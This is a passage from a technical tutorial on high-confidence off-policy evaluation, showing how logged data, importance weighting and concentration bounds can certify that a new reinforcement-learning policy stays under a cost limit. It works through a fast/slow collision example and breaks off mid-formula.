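# High-confidence off-policy evaluation: certifying from logged data that a new policy respects a cost limit

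## What a certificate from logged data claims

Off-policy evaluation uses records of what happened under one decision-making policy to estimate how another would perform. For example, a hospital may have years of records from its current dosing rule and want to know how a new rule would do before any patient receives it. High-confidence off-policy evaluation requires a bound with a stated error rate, not just an estimate, so that someone can decide whether the new policy should run at all.

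The problem took this form in digital marketing, where Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, wanted evidence about a new rule for choosing advertisements before using it on customers. They noted the same need in medicine, for example in automatic dosing of the anaesthetic propofol. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives a worked example. He used 100,000 simulated user histories, most of them from a policy with a click rate of 0.00432, to put a 95% lower bound of 0.00447 on the click rate of a proposed replacement. When he ran the replacement in the simulator, its click rate was 0.00496. The true gain was about 15%, but the lower bound justified claiming only about 3%.

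*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to buses that may leave their route to collect passengers, and calls the result a "deploy-or-not certificate". *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) argues that a policy learned from hospital records should stay out of use until someone can certify that it improves on current practice. Much of this work puts a lower bound on reward. Most of the mathematics carries over to the upper bound on cost that a safety claim needs, with one pitfall described below.

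### States, actions, costs and the log

The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. An episode starts in some state, such as a patient's readings or a car's position. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The chosen action earns a reward and incurs a cost, and the environment moves at random to a next state that depends only on the present state and action. After H decisions (the horizon) the episode ends. Write R(π) for the expected total reward per episode under a policy π, and C(π) for the expected total cost. The task, in the form that Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is to

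maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. If reward and cost went into one score, enough speed could make up for any number of collisions. A separate limit rules that trade out.

C(π) is an average over episodes, so a policy can be within the limit even if many of its episodes exceed it. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, trained controllers for fifteen simulated robot tasks and kept mean cost within budget on twelve. Pooling episodes from all fifteen tasks, they estimated the probability that a single episode exceeded its budget as 0.224.

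The log contains n episodes produced by one or more behavior policies. It records each episode's states, actions, rewards and costs, and the probability that the behavior policy gave to each action it took. The target policy is the new one, whose cost the analyst must judge without running it.

A small example will serve throughout. Each decision is "fast" or "slow", and for now each episode holds one decision. Going fast incurs a cost of 1 (a collision, say) with probability 0.2, and going slow incurs it with probability 0.05. The old policy, which produced the log, goes fast with probability 0.2. The new one goes fast with probability 0.4. Their true costs per decision are

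old: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08

new: 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11

and the limit is 0.15. The new policy is therefore acceptable, although the analyst does not know it. A policy that always went fast would cost 0.20 and break the limit.

A typical log of 1,000 decisions would hold about 200 fast ones with 40 collisions and 800 slow ones with 40 collisions. The average over the whole log, 0.08, estimates the old policy's collision rate. To estimate the new policy's rate, the analyst can compute the collision rate for each action and weight it by how often the new policy takes that action, which gives 0.11. This is seldom possible with real logs, because with many states and long episodes hardly any two episodes match. The usual method instead weights each whole episode by how much more or less probable its actions are under the new policy than under the old one.

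### Estimate, bound, prediction interval, certificate

The figure 0.11 is a point estimate. Another log of the same length might have given 0.09 or 0.13, and the estimate alone does not show this spread.

An upper confidence bound is a number U, computed from the log, such that C(π) ≤ U with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate the analyst accepts. With δ = 0.05, an estimate of 0.11 has an upper bound near 0.13 if it comes from 1,000 decisions and above 0.17 if it comes from 100.

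The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a true statement over repeated logs. The target policy, δ and the true cost are fixed, but the log is random, and so is U. Once the analyst has computed U = 0.13, the statement "the true cost is at most 0.13" is either true or false. Thomas warns against the common mistake of reading the 95% as the probability that this particular statement is true.

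A prediction interval concerns the cost of the next episode, which under the new policy is 1 with probability 0.11 and 0 otherwise. To contain that cost 95% of the time, the interval must include both 0 and 1, and more data will not narrow it. The confidence bound, by contrast, approaches 0.11 as the log grows.

A certificate is a decision. The procedure approves the policy if U ≤ d and otherwise returns No Solution Found. Its guarantee takes one step to derive. A wrong approval requires U ≤ d while C(π) > d, so U must lie below the true cost, and that happens with probability at most δ. Hence

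Pr(approve and C(π) > d) ≤ δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the log. In the example, 1,000 decisions with a bound of 0.13 would earn approval. With 100 decisions and a bound above 0.17 the same harmless policy would get No Solution Found, so that answer is no evidence of danger.

A certificate concerns only the cost limit, so an approved policy may still perform poorly. Steier surveys more ambitious guarantees, which require the learned policy to come within a set distance of the best possible policy.

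### What δ leaves open

The guarantee is that the probability of a policy being both approved and over the limit is at most δ. Someone whose policy was approved would rather know the probability that it is over the limit given that it passed, which can be far larger than δ.

Suppose an organization tests 1,000 proposed policies, each on its own log, with δ = 0.05. Suppose also that 5% of the policies over the cost limit pass, which is the highest error rate the guarantee allows.

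| Policies over the limit | Share of acceptable policies that pass | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30% | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 900 | 90% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 500 | 90% | 450 | 25 | 5% |

The guarantee holds in every row, since wrong approvals never exceed 50 in 1,000. But where most proposals are bad and the data are thin, more than half of the approvals are mistakes. Dividing the joint probability by the probability of approval gives the general rule:

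Pr(over the limit, given approval) ≤ δ / Pr(approve).

In the top row the procedure approves 7.5% of proposals, so the rule allows up to 67%, and the actual figure is 60%.

Thomas gives an extreme case in which no policy can meet the requirement. Whatever the data, an algorithm returns No Solution Found with probability 1 − δ and otherwise returns some policy. Every policy it returns is bad, but the algorithm satisfies the definition of safety because it returns one with probability only δ.

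This can happen in practice too. Haroon and Fleming's certificate concerns the share of unsafe episodes in a set of training episodes, but the logic is the same. They redrew their calibration sample 2,000 times for each setting and found joint error rates of at most 0.078 against a δ of 0.1. On one task, a simulated walking robot called Ant, the procedure issued a certificate in under 1% of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. They suggest reporting an estimate of the approval rate beside the certificate, along with the bound that follows from it. This seems right for policies as well, because an approval from a procedure that almost never approves anything is weak evidence, however small its δ.

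### The six premises

A bound can be proved valid under stated assumptions, but the guarantee also depends on how the data were logged, how the analyst worked and where the policy will run.

1. The log records the action probabilities correctly. In the set-up of Thomas, each episode carries a label naming the policy that produced it, and the probabilities follow from the label. Suppose the log gives the chance of "fast" as 0.2 when it was really 0.1. Fast decisions are then scarcer in the log than the analyst believes. An estimate that reweights by the recorded probabilities gives their collisions too little weight and settles near 0.07 instead of 0.11, however long the log.

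2. Every action the target policy may take had a positive chance of entering the log. This condition is called support. If the old policy had never gone fast, the log would show only the slow part of the new policy's cost, 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Here is the trap in moving from reward to cost. Thomas proved that without support the importance-weighted estimate of reward is, on average, never too high, so a lower bound on reward survives. For cost the same shortfall is dangerous, because it pulls an upper bound down. There is a way round it. The analyst can bound from below the amount by which cost falls short of its maximum, which amounts to charging every unlogged action the maximum cost. In the example that gives at least 0.43, which is valid and far too high to approve anything.

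3. The episodes are independent. The inequality that Thomas and colleagues derived allows several behavior policies in one log, but it needs independent episodes. Independence fails if the same patient returns again and again, or if one icy week accounts for most of the collisions. Suppose the 1,000 decisions were really 100 batches of ten identical outcomes. The log would then hold only as much information as 100 decisions. The honest bound would lie above 0.17, and the approval at 0.13 would be unfounded.

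4. The bound is valid. An exact bound keeps its error rate at or below δ at every sample size, given the other premises. An approximate bound does so only in the limit of large samples, and in return it usually needs much less data. The figures of 0.13 and 0.17 above are approximate, since they treat the estimate's error as following a bell curve. Thomas calls an algorithm that relies on an approximate bound "semi-safe".

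5. The analyst fixed the policy before examining the test data. If an analyst tests two policies that are both over the limit and accepts either one that passes, the chance of a wrong approval can reach 2δ. A search through thousands of policies leaves no useful ceiling. Thomas tried choosing and testing on the same log in preliminary experiments and found error rates well above the intended level. The point applies to newer methods as well. Kang and colleagues train a neural network to predict the confidence bound for each policy, and then search for the policy with the best prediction. The δ behind the original bound does not carry over to the winner of such a search unless fresh data test it.

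6. Deployment resembles the log. Thomas gives two examples of how this fails: a robot whose parts have worn since the logging, and a treatment policy based on records from before a bacterium became resistant to the drug. In both, the old data make the new policy look better than it will prove to be. Collecting a longer log by reaching further back narrows the bound and can make this problem worse, because the added episodes come from a world still less like the present one.

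## Estimating a new policy's cost by importance weighting

Weighting logged episodes by how much more likely the new policy makes them is a form of importance sampling, which uses draws from one distribution to estimate an average under another. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, worked out how to apply it to sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how machines learn policies from experience, credits them with the idea.

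### Deriving the estimate

Write h for a complete episode and c(h) for its total cost. The target policy's expected cost is a sum over all possible episodes, with each cost multiplied by the probability of its episode:

C(π) = Σ Pr(h | π) × c(h).

The log holds no episodes from π, only episodes from the behavior policy b. So multiply and divide each term by Pr(h | b):

C(π) = Σ Pr(h | b) × [Pr(h | π) / Pr(h | b)] × c(h).

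This is an average over the kind of episode that the log does hold, with each cost multiplied by the ratio in brackets. The ratio looks impossible to compute, because the probability of an episode depends on how traffic or patients behave, which nobody knows exactly. Written out, though, it is a product of two kinds of factor:

Pr(h | π) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_H|s_H).

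The factors marked p belong to the environment: the chance of the starting state and of each later move. If costs are partly random, their probabilities are further factors of this kind. Pr(h | b) contains exactly the same environment factors, so they cancel and leave the importance weight:

w(h) = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / b(a_H|s_H)].

The analyst knows every term in it, because the log records b and the new policy supplies π. The estimate is the average weighted cost over the n logged episodes:

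Ĉ = (1/n) × Σ wᵢcᵢ.

### Why it is right on average

An estimate is unbiased if its average over repeated logs equals the true value. To prove this for Ĉ, take one logged episode. It is h with probability Pr(h | b), so its weighted cost has the expected value

Σ Pr(h | b) × [Pr(h | π) / Pr(h | b)] × c(h) = Σ Pr(h | π) × c(h) = C(π).

The average of n such terms has the same expected value for any n. If several behavior policies produced the log, the denominator for each episode uses the probabilities of the policy that generated it, and the argument still holds.

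The proof uses four of the six premises. It needs support because the sum on the left covers only episodes that b can produce. It needs correct logged probabilities because otherwise the b in the weight does not cancel the b that generated the data. The environment must be the same at deployment because otherwise the p factors in the numerator and denominator differ. Finally, π must not depend on the log. The proof does not need independence, because expected values add up whether or not the episodes are related. A log made of 100 batches of ten identical outcomes still gives an unbiased estimate, but a much more variable one than 1,000 independent episodes would give.

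Setting every cost to 1 in the same proof shows that the weights average 1 over repeated logs, so the analyst can check a log without collecting more data by averaging its weights. An average far from 1 means that the recorded probabilities are wrong or that the log happens to lack some of the episodes that matter for the estimate.

### The fast/slow example

With one decision per episode, the weight is a single ratio. A fast decision gets 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and a slow one gets 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The typical log of 1,000 decisions had 40 fast collisions and 40 slow ones, so the estimate is (40 × 2 + 40 × 0.75) / 1,000 = 0.11, which is the true cost.

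Other logs will give other figures. Only collisions contribute to the sum. A logged decision is a fast collision with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a slow collision with probability 0.8 × 0.05, which is also 0.04. Hence, for a single weighted cost,

mean: 0.04 × 2 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.11

mean square: 0.04 × 4 + 0.04 × 0.5625 = 0.1825

variance: 0.1825 − 0.11² ≈ 0.170.

Over 1,000 decisions, that variance gives a standard error of about 0.013, which puts the approximate upper bound near 0.13. If the analyst had run the new policy directly, the variance would have been 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.098.

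Longer episodes require multiplying more ratios together, which makes the weighted costs very uneven. Thomas shows this in a gridworld, a small simulated maze. He took 500,000 episodes from a policy that moved at random and used them to evaluate a better policy, whose true score was 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted scores averaged 0.900, in line with the proof, but about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68. An estimate from only a few of those episodes would usually have been far too low, and occasionally far too high.

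### Weighting each cost by what came before it

The ordinary weight multiplies a collision at the second decision by the ratios for every later action, though none of those actions can have caused it. Precup and colleagues removed the later ratios. In their per-decision version, the cost at moment t carries only the product of the first t ratios:

Ĉ_PD = (1/n) × ΣᵢΣₜ wᵢ,₁:ₜ × cᵢ,ₜ.

This estimate is still unbiased, because the earlier proof applies to each moment's cost separately, with the episode treated as if it stopped there. The later ratios average 1 regardless of what happened before them, so removing them leaves the mean unchanged and usually lowers the variance. In a fast/slow episode of two decisions, where each collision depends only on the current action, the variance falls from 0.474 to 0.402.

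How much the per-decision estimate helps depends on when the costs occur. Thomas tested it with rewards shifted so that none was negative, which makes them behave like costs. When rewards came steadily through the episode, the ordinary estimate's mean squared error was about 15 times that of the per-decision estimate. When most of the reward came at the end, the per-decision error was 72% of the ordinary error. This is discouraging for safety work, because a crash often ends the episode. If the crash is the only cost, every action comes before it and the two estimates are identical.

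### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Suppose that by chance the old policy went fast 240 times in 1,000 instead of 200, with 48 fast collisions and 38 slow ones. The collision rate for each action is exactly right, but the ordinary estimate is (48 × 2 + 38 × 0.75) / 1,000 = 0.1245, because the log has too many fast decisions in it. The weights reveal the excess, since they add up to 1,050. The self-normalized estimate divides by that sum instead of by n:

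Ĉ_SN = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Here it gives 0.119, which removes a little under half of the error.

The self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of logged costs, so it stays within their range, whereas the ordinary estimate can exceed the largest possible cost. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) study single decisions and use this stability to derive a confidence bound, which needs a separate correction for bias.

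The self-normalized estimate is biased towards the old policy's cost. With one logged episode the weight cancels, so the estimate is that episode's cost, which on average is the old policy's 0.08 in the example rather than the new policy's 0.11. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and is only about −0.00005 at 1,000 decisions, but it matters when very few episodes carry most of the weight. In one of Thomas's gridworld comparisons, the logging policy scored 0.90 and the target policy 0.97. A single sequence of moves made up half of the target policy's episodes but had a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ under the logging policy. After four million episodes, the self-normalized estimate had moved little from 0.90 towards 0.97. This error is cautious when estimating a reward, but when estimating a cost it would make a riskier policy look almost as safe as the old one.

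The self-normalized estimate also has a stricter support condition. The log must be able to contain the target policy's harmless episodes as well as its costly ones, because both count toward the denominator (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*).

To combine self-normalization with per-decision weights, Thomas normalizes at each moment separately and then adds up the moments. Precup and colleagues had instead divided the whole per-decision sum by the sum of the weights at all moments. They stated that the result converges to the true cost as the log grows, but Thomas showed that it does not. If the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate converges to the true total divided by H, so with ten decisions it is a tenth of the true cost.

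### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of episodes from the target policy that would give an equally precise estimate. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) defines it through the ratio of the two estimates' variances. Analysts seldom know those variances, so they generally use the approximation n / E[w²]. In the example, the mean squared weight is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.5625 = 1.25, so 1,000 logged decisions give an effective sample size of 800. From a log, analysts compute the effective sample size as (Σw)² / Σw².

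The figure of 800 is too high. The variances above give 1,000 × 0.098 / 0.170, or about 575, for the ordinary estimate, and a similar calculation gives about 620 for the self-normalized one. Half of the collisions in the log come from fast decisions, which make up only a fifth of the data and carry the large weight. The approximation misses this because it doesn't include costs. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the omission to a term dropped in the original derivation. They warn that the same weighted samples can be good for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another. The approximation also never falls below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance.

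The effective sample size is still worth computing. Owen simulated a software project with ten tasks to estimate the probability that it would take more than 70 days. He made all the tasks run longer in the simulation, then weighted the results to correct for the change. The 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one run held 43% of the total weight.

### Rare costs

Owen got a much better result when he lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. From 200,000 runs, he estimated the probability at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1% of that. Much of importance sampling's reputation comes from problems like this, where the user decides what to sample. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it similarly for a robot, Go2, that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Plain testing would take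 roughly 2,800 runs to show one failure, so the test scenarios are drawn from a distribution chosen for the purpose.

With logged data, we can't choose the distribution the episodes are sampled from. The ideal data for estimating a cost would contain each episode in proportion to its probability under the target policy times its cost, so almost all the episodes would be accidents. Real logs usually come from a policy that someone chose partly because it avoids accidents.

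To see how bad this can get, change the example so that going slow is perfectly safe and fast decisions still cause a collision with probability 0.2. The old policy goes fast once in a thousand decisions. The new one goes fast with probability 0.9, so its true cost is 0.18, over the limit of 0.15. Each fast decision now has a weight of 900 and each slow one a weight of about 0.1. These are the logs of 1,000 decisions that an analyst might receive:

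| Fast decisions logged | Collisions logged | Share of logs | Ordinary estimate | Average weight | Computed effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 0 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 29% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 16% | 0 | 1.9 or more | 2.2 or more |
| 1 | 1 | 7% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 or more | 1 or more | 11% | 0.9 or more | 1.9 or more | 2.2 or more |

The ordinary estimate is unbiased and averages 0.18 over all these logs, but in any single log it is either zero or at least 0.9. It is zero in the 82% of logs that contain no collision. The per-decision and self-normalized estimates are also zero in those logs, because every recorded cost is zero and reweighting can't change that. Neither the average weight nor the effective sample size is enough alone to detect the problem. If the log contains no fast decisions, all the weights are equal and the effective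 sample size is a perfect 1,000, but the average weight is only 0.1. If it contains one fast decision, the average weight looks perfect and only the effective sample size shows that something is wrong.

Worse, when the estimate is zero, the sample variance is zero too. An approximate bound that adds a multiple of the standard error to the estimate would then be zero, and the analyst would approve this policy 82% of the time even though δ is nominally 5%.

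Rewards can be just as rare. In the advertising problem that Thomas and colleagues studied, choosing between advertisements at random earned a click only about 0.38% of the time. But when clicks are missing from the log, a good policy tends to go unused, whereas missing collisions can lead to the approval of a dangerous policy.

More data helps, but slowly. By Owen's rule, estimating an event's probability ε to within about 10% takes about 100/ε draws. Fast collisions have probability 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 in this log, so the analyst needs about 500,000 logged decisions. Running the new policy directly would give the same precision in about 460 decisions, but would cause about 80 collisions.

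The same thing can happen without any single rare action. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill simulated a chain of ten states in which going left gave an immediate reward of 1 and going right gave no reward until the far end, where it gave 10 per step. The logging policy chose each direction with equal probability and rarely reached the far end. They compared a policy that nearly always went left with a much better one that nearly always went right. With 1,000 episodes, the worse policy got the higher estimate about 60% of the time under ordinary weighting and about 95% of the time under self-normalized weighting.

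In their other example, half of the episodes lasted two steps and half lasted 80. A policy that earned an average of 39.5 per episode, almost all of it in the long ones, had a median estimate of 0.010 with ordinary weights and 0.020 with self-normalized ones. The estimates would be just as low if the units were harms instead of rewards. Doroudi and colleagues note that in the chain example, a person looking at the data, or a simple model fitted to it, would find the pattern that the weights miss. They regard this as a drawback of assuming almost nothing about the policies, and it is one reason for using doubly robust estimates, which add a model to the weights.

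## From an estimate to an upper confidence bound

An upper confidence bound adds a margin to the importance-weighted estimate. This margin can come from a concentration inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent random quantities is far from its expected value. Concentration inequalities hold at every sample size.

Here the random quantities are the weighted costs, X = w × c, one per episode. They are never negative, and b denotes the largest value X can take. In the fast/slow example b is 2, because a fast collision has a cost of 1 and a weight of 2.

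### Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, uses only n, δ and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C(π) ≤ Ĉ + b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose δ = 0.05 and each outcome appears in a log of 2,000 decisions exactly as often as expected, so that the sample mean is 0.11 and the sample variance is 0.170. The margin is 2 × √(3.00 / 4,000) ≈ 0.055, so the upper bound is 0.165. This exceeds the limit of 0.15, so the answer is No Solution Found.

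Hoeffding's margin allows for the largest variance that quantities between 0 and 2 can have, which is 1. The actual variance is about a sixth of that. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that uses the sample variance V:

C(π) ≤ Ĉ + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The margin still depends on the range b, but b is divided by n instead of √n, so it matters less as the log grows. In the example, the two terms of the margin are 0.025 and 0.009. The bound is 0.144, so the policy passes.

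The 2/δ arises because the proof combines two statements, each with error probability δ/2. The first is Bennett's inequality, which gives a margin when the true variance is known. The second limits how far the true standard deviation can exceed the sample one. If the analyst had known the variance, Bennett's inequality alone would have given 0.134. Wang and Ramdas (2024), in *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, point out that splitting δ evenly keeps the margin too wide however long the log is, by about 11% at δ = 0.05. They instead give nearly all of δ to Bennett's inequality, and the excess then vanishes in large samples. At 2,000 decisions this doesn't help yet, as the bound comes out at 0.145.

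### When the largest possible weight is enormous

Both bounds require b, and b grows very fast with episode length. If the new policy can be three times as likely as the old one to take an action, the weight over 20 decisions can reach 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion.

Thomas and colleagues met this problem in a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They logged 100,000 episodes of 20 steps and scaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns had a mean of 0.191. The largest one observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 10^9.4. They then computed four 95% lower bounds on the new policy's expected return:

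| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Since the return can't be negative, the last two are worthless.

Anderson's 1969 bound uses the whole distribution of the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of falling below any value differs from the fraction of the sample below it by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), which is 0.0043 here. To get a lower bound on the mean, the analyst counts the top 0.43% of the observed values as zero, which doesn't require b. The bound is loose for this log because those few values supplied about 70% of the mean. It also requires identically distributed values, which in practice means a log from a single behavior policy.

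The truncation bound, which Thomas and colleagues introduced, replaces each X by Y = min(X, k) for some threshold k. Cutting off large values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. And Y has range k, so the empirical Bernstein bound becomes usable:

E[X] ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7k ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is now the sample variance of Y. A large k makes the last term large, and a small k throws away too much of the mean. In mountain car the best k was around 100, at which the last term is only about 0.009. The theorem holds for a k fixed in advance, so the analyst can't tune it on the data that go into the bound. Thomas and colleagues used a twentieth of the episodes to find the k with the best predicted bound, and computed the bound from the rest. They describe this way of choosing k as ad hoc.

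They also applied the bound to advertising, using a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 decisions, and the new one 0.086. With 2 million logged users the lower bound was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. They then ran the new policy in the simulator for another million users, and the bound from all 6 million was 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, which must be a misplaced decimal point). Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. Requiring 2 million users is reasonable for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but not for most hospitals.

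Each of the three bounds has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. This would matter in a real certificate, because the decision to collect more data came after looking at the result so far.

### The direction problem

These results are lower bounds on return, but a safety claim needs an upper bound on cost. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound give both lower and upper bounds if b is known. Truncation is suitable only for lower bounds because it lowers the mean, making a lower bound more conservative but an upper bound too low.

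The policy that always goes fast has a true cost of 0.20, which is over the limit. Under this policy a logged fast decision has a weight of 5, so the weighted cost is 5 with probability 0.04 and otherwise 0. If the analyst truncates the weighted cost at 3, its mean falls to 0.12, which is under the limit. An upper bound computed from the truncated values approaches 0.12 as the log grows, so with a long enough log the analyst will almost certainly approve the policy.

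Anderson's bound has the same asymmetry. For an upper bound, the analyst must move 0.43% of the probability to the largest possible value instead of to zero. In mountain car, that would give an upper bound of several million on a quantity between 0 and 1. Missing support also lowers the estimate, as the first section showed.

The remedy is to bound the amount by which cost falls short of its maximum. Let M be the largest possible cost of an episode, and call M − c(h) the shortfall. It is never negative, and its expected value under the target policy is M − C(π). Weighting and truncating it gives

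E[min(w × (M − c), k)] ≤ E[w × (M − c)] ≤ M − C(π).

The first inequality holds because truncation only lowers a mean. The second is an equality if the log has support, and otherwise holds because the missing episodes would have added something non-negative. So if L is a lower bound on the left-hand side with error probability δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ

C(π) ≤ M − L.

Both errors now make the bound more cautious, and the certificate no longer depends on the support premise.

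The drawback is that harmless episodes, which added nothing to the weighted cost, add their full weight to the weighted shortfall. In the example, the weighted shortfall is 2 with probability 0.16 (a safe fast decision), 0.75 with probability 0.76 (a safe slow one) and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.89, the correct value, but its variance is 0.275, compared with 0.170 for the weighted cost. The empirical Bernstein bound on cost rises from 0.144 to 0.1505, and the policy narrowly fails. It would have passed with about 40 more decisions.

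For rare harms, bounding the shortfall requires far more data than bounding the weighted cost. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 decisions, and the new policy never causes any. With the same weights, the policy could be approved using the empirical Bernstein bound on the weighted cost after about 172,000 decisions without a collision. Using the bound on the shortfall would take about 184 million, because the data must show that the weights average 1 to within one part in 10,000. An analyst who can vouch for support and knows the largest weight should therefore bound a rare cost directly. Without that knowledge, bounding the shortfall is the safe choice, though it may well lead to no policy being approved.

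### Student's t and the bootstrap

The simplest approximate bound, used in the first section, treats the average as normally distributed. At δ = 0.05 it adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which gives an upper bound of 0.125 in the example. Student's t bound replaces 1.645 with a slightly larger number because the variance is estimated, but with 2,000 decisions the difference is negligible.

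The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the log. The analyst draws n values from the log with replacement, takes their mean, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The 5th percentile of those means is a rough 95% lower bound. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts the percentile to account for skewness and for any difference between the original mean and the median of the resampled means.

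Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, tested these methods on a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a long upper tail. They drew between 20 and 2,000 values, computed 95% lower bounds on the mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. The truncation bound never exceeded the true mean, which shows how conservative it is. The Student's t bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. The error rate of BCa stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. They argue that the normal approximation may be less false than the assumption that the environment never changes, and note that medical researchers rely on BCa.

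There are two reasons not to rely on this encouraging result for a cost limit. First, this gamma distribution has a mild tail. The largest of 100,000 draws would typically be about seven times the mean, whereas in mountain car it was more than 1,600 times the mean. Second, the test concerned lower bounds. When a distribution has a long upper tail, a sample without extreme values has both a low mean and a low variance, so the t method's lower bound errs on the safe side, but its upper bound is too low more often than intended. By the standard first-order correction for skewness, a 95% upper bound from 20 of these gamma values would be wrong between 8% and 9% of the time.

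Neither Student's t nor the bootstrap would have stopped the dangerous policy of the previous section, which passed in 82% of logs. The bootstrap doesn't help because every resample of a log without collisions also has no collisions. If we bound the shortfall instead, a log with no fast decisions gives a very low estimate of the shortfall, and a log with one or two gives an enormous standard error. With a t bound on the shortfall, the policy would therefore pass in only about 0.1% of logs. This is still not a guarantee, but the remaining error now tends to be on the cautious side.

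### Tighter exact bounds

Several later methods try to come closer to the approximate bounds without giving up exactness.

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, wanted a bound for continuous actions, where the largest weight may not exist. If both policies draw actions from a bell curve and the new one has the larger variance, the weights have no upper limit. They require only that the weights have finite variance, which for one-dimensional bell curves means that the new policy's variance is less than twice the old one's. Their margin is

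M × √((1 − δ) D / (δn)),

where D is the mean squared weight. (D is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.) They state it as a lower bound on return, but the inequality behind it, Cantelli's, works equally well upwards. In the example D is 1.25 and the upper bound is 0.219, far worse than Hoeffding's. The dependence on δ is also poor: a tenfold smaller δ makes the margin more than three times as wide. And for whole episodes D depends on how the environment behaves, so an analyst who estimates it from the log no longer has an exact bound.

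Kuzborskij and colleagues compute a lower bound on a policy's value from the self-normalized estimate. They subtract a margin that grows as the weight concentrates on fewer decisions, multiply by a factor of at most 1 to correct for bias, and subtract a little more for the randomness of the situations. They compute the first two corrections by repeatedly simulating new actions from the behavior policy. On logs of 10,000 decisions with an effective sample size of 655, their lower bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions. Empirical likelihood, a method with only a large-sample guarantee, gave bounds that were very close to the true value on average but exceeded it more often than δ allowed when δ was small.

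Their theorem covers single decisions in which exactly one action earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. This makes it hard to use for safety, because applying it to the shortfall would require exactly one safe action in every situation. They expect the method could also yield an upper bound, but do not derive one.

In *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025) build a lower bound from a betting game. Suppose we want to test whether a non-negative quantity Y has mean ν. A gambler who thinks the mean is higher starts with one dollar and stakes a fraction s of their current wealth on each episode, which multiplies that wealth by 1 − s + sY/ν. If the mean is ν, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the analyst can reject every ν at which the gambler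 would have reached 20 dollars, and the smallest ν that remains is a 95% lower bound on the mean.

The game requires no largest value, no threshold and no data set aside to choose a threshold. Ryu and colleagues also avoid choosing s by averaging the wealth over all possible stakes. The bound holds at all sample sizes at once, so the analyst can recompute it as the log grows without using up more of δ. This would have suited the advertising experiment. Ryu and colleagues say that finding a direct upper bound for quantities without a largest value is a hard problem, and they get theirs by betting on the shortfall. In the example, this gives a bound of about 0.147, so the policy passes, whereas it narrowly failed under the empirical Bernstein bound on the shortfall. A quicker version, which they used in their experiments, gives 0.154.

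Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, use a softer kind of truncation. They replace each weighted value Y by ln(1 + λY)/λ, which is close to Y when Y is small and grows slowly when it is large. With

L = (1/n) × Σ ln(1 + λYᵢ)/λ − ln(1/δ)/(λn),

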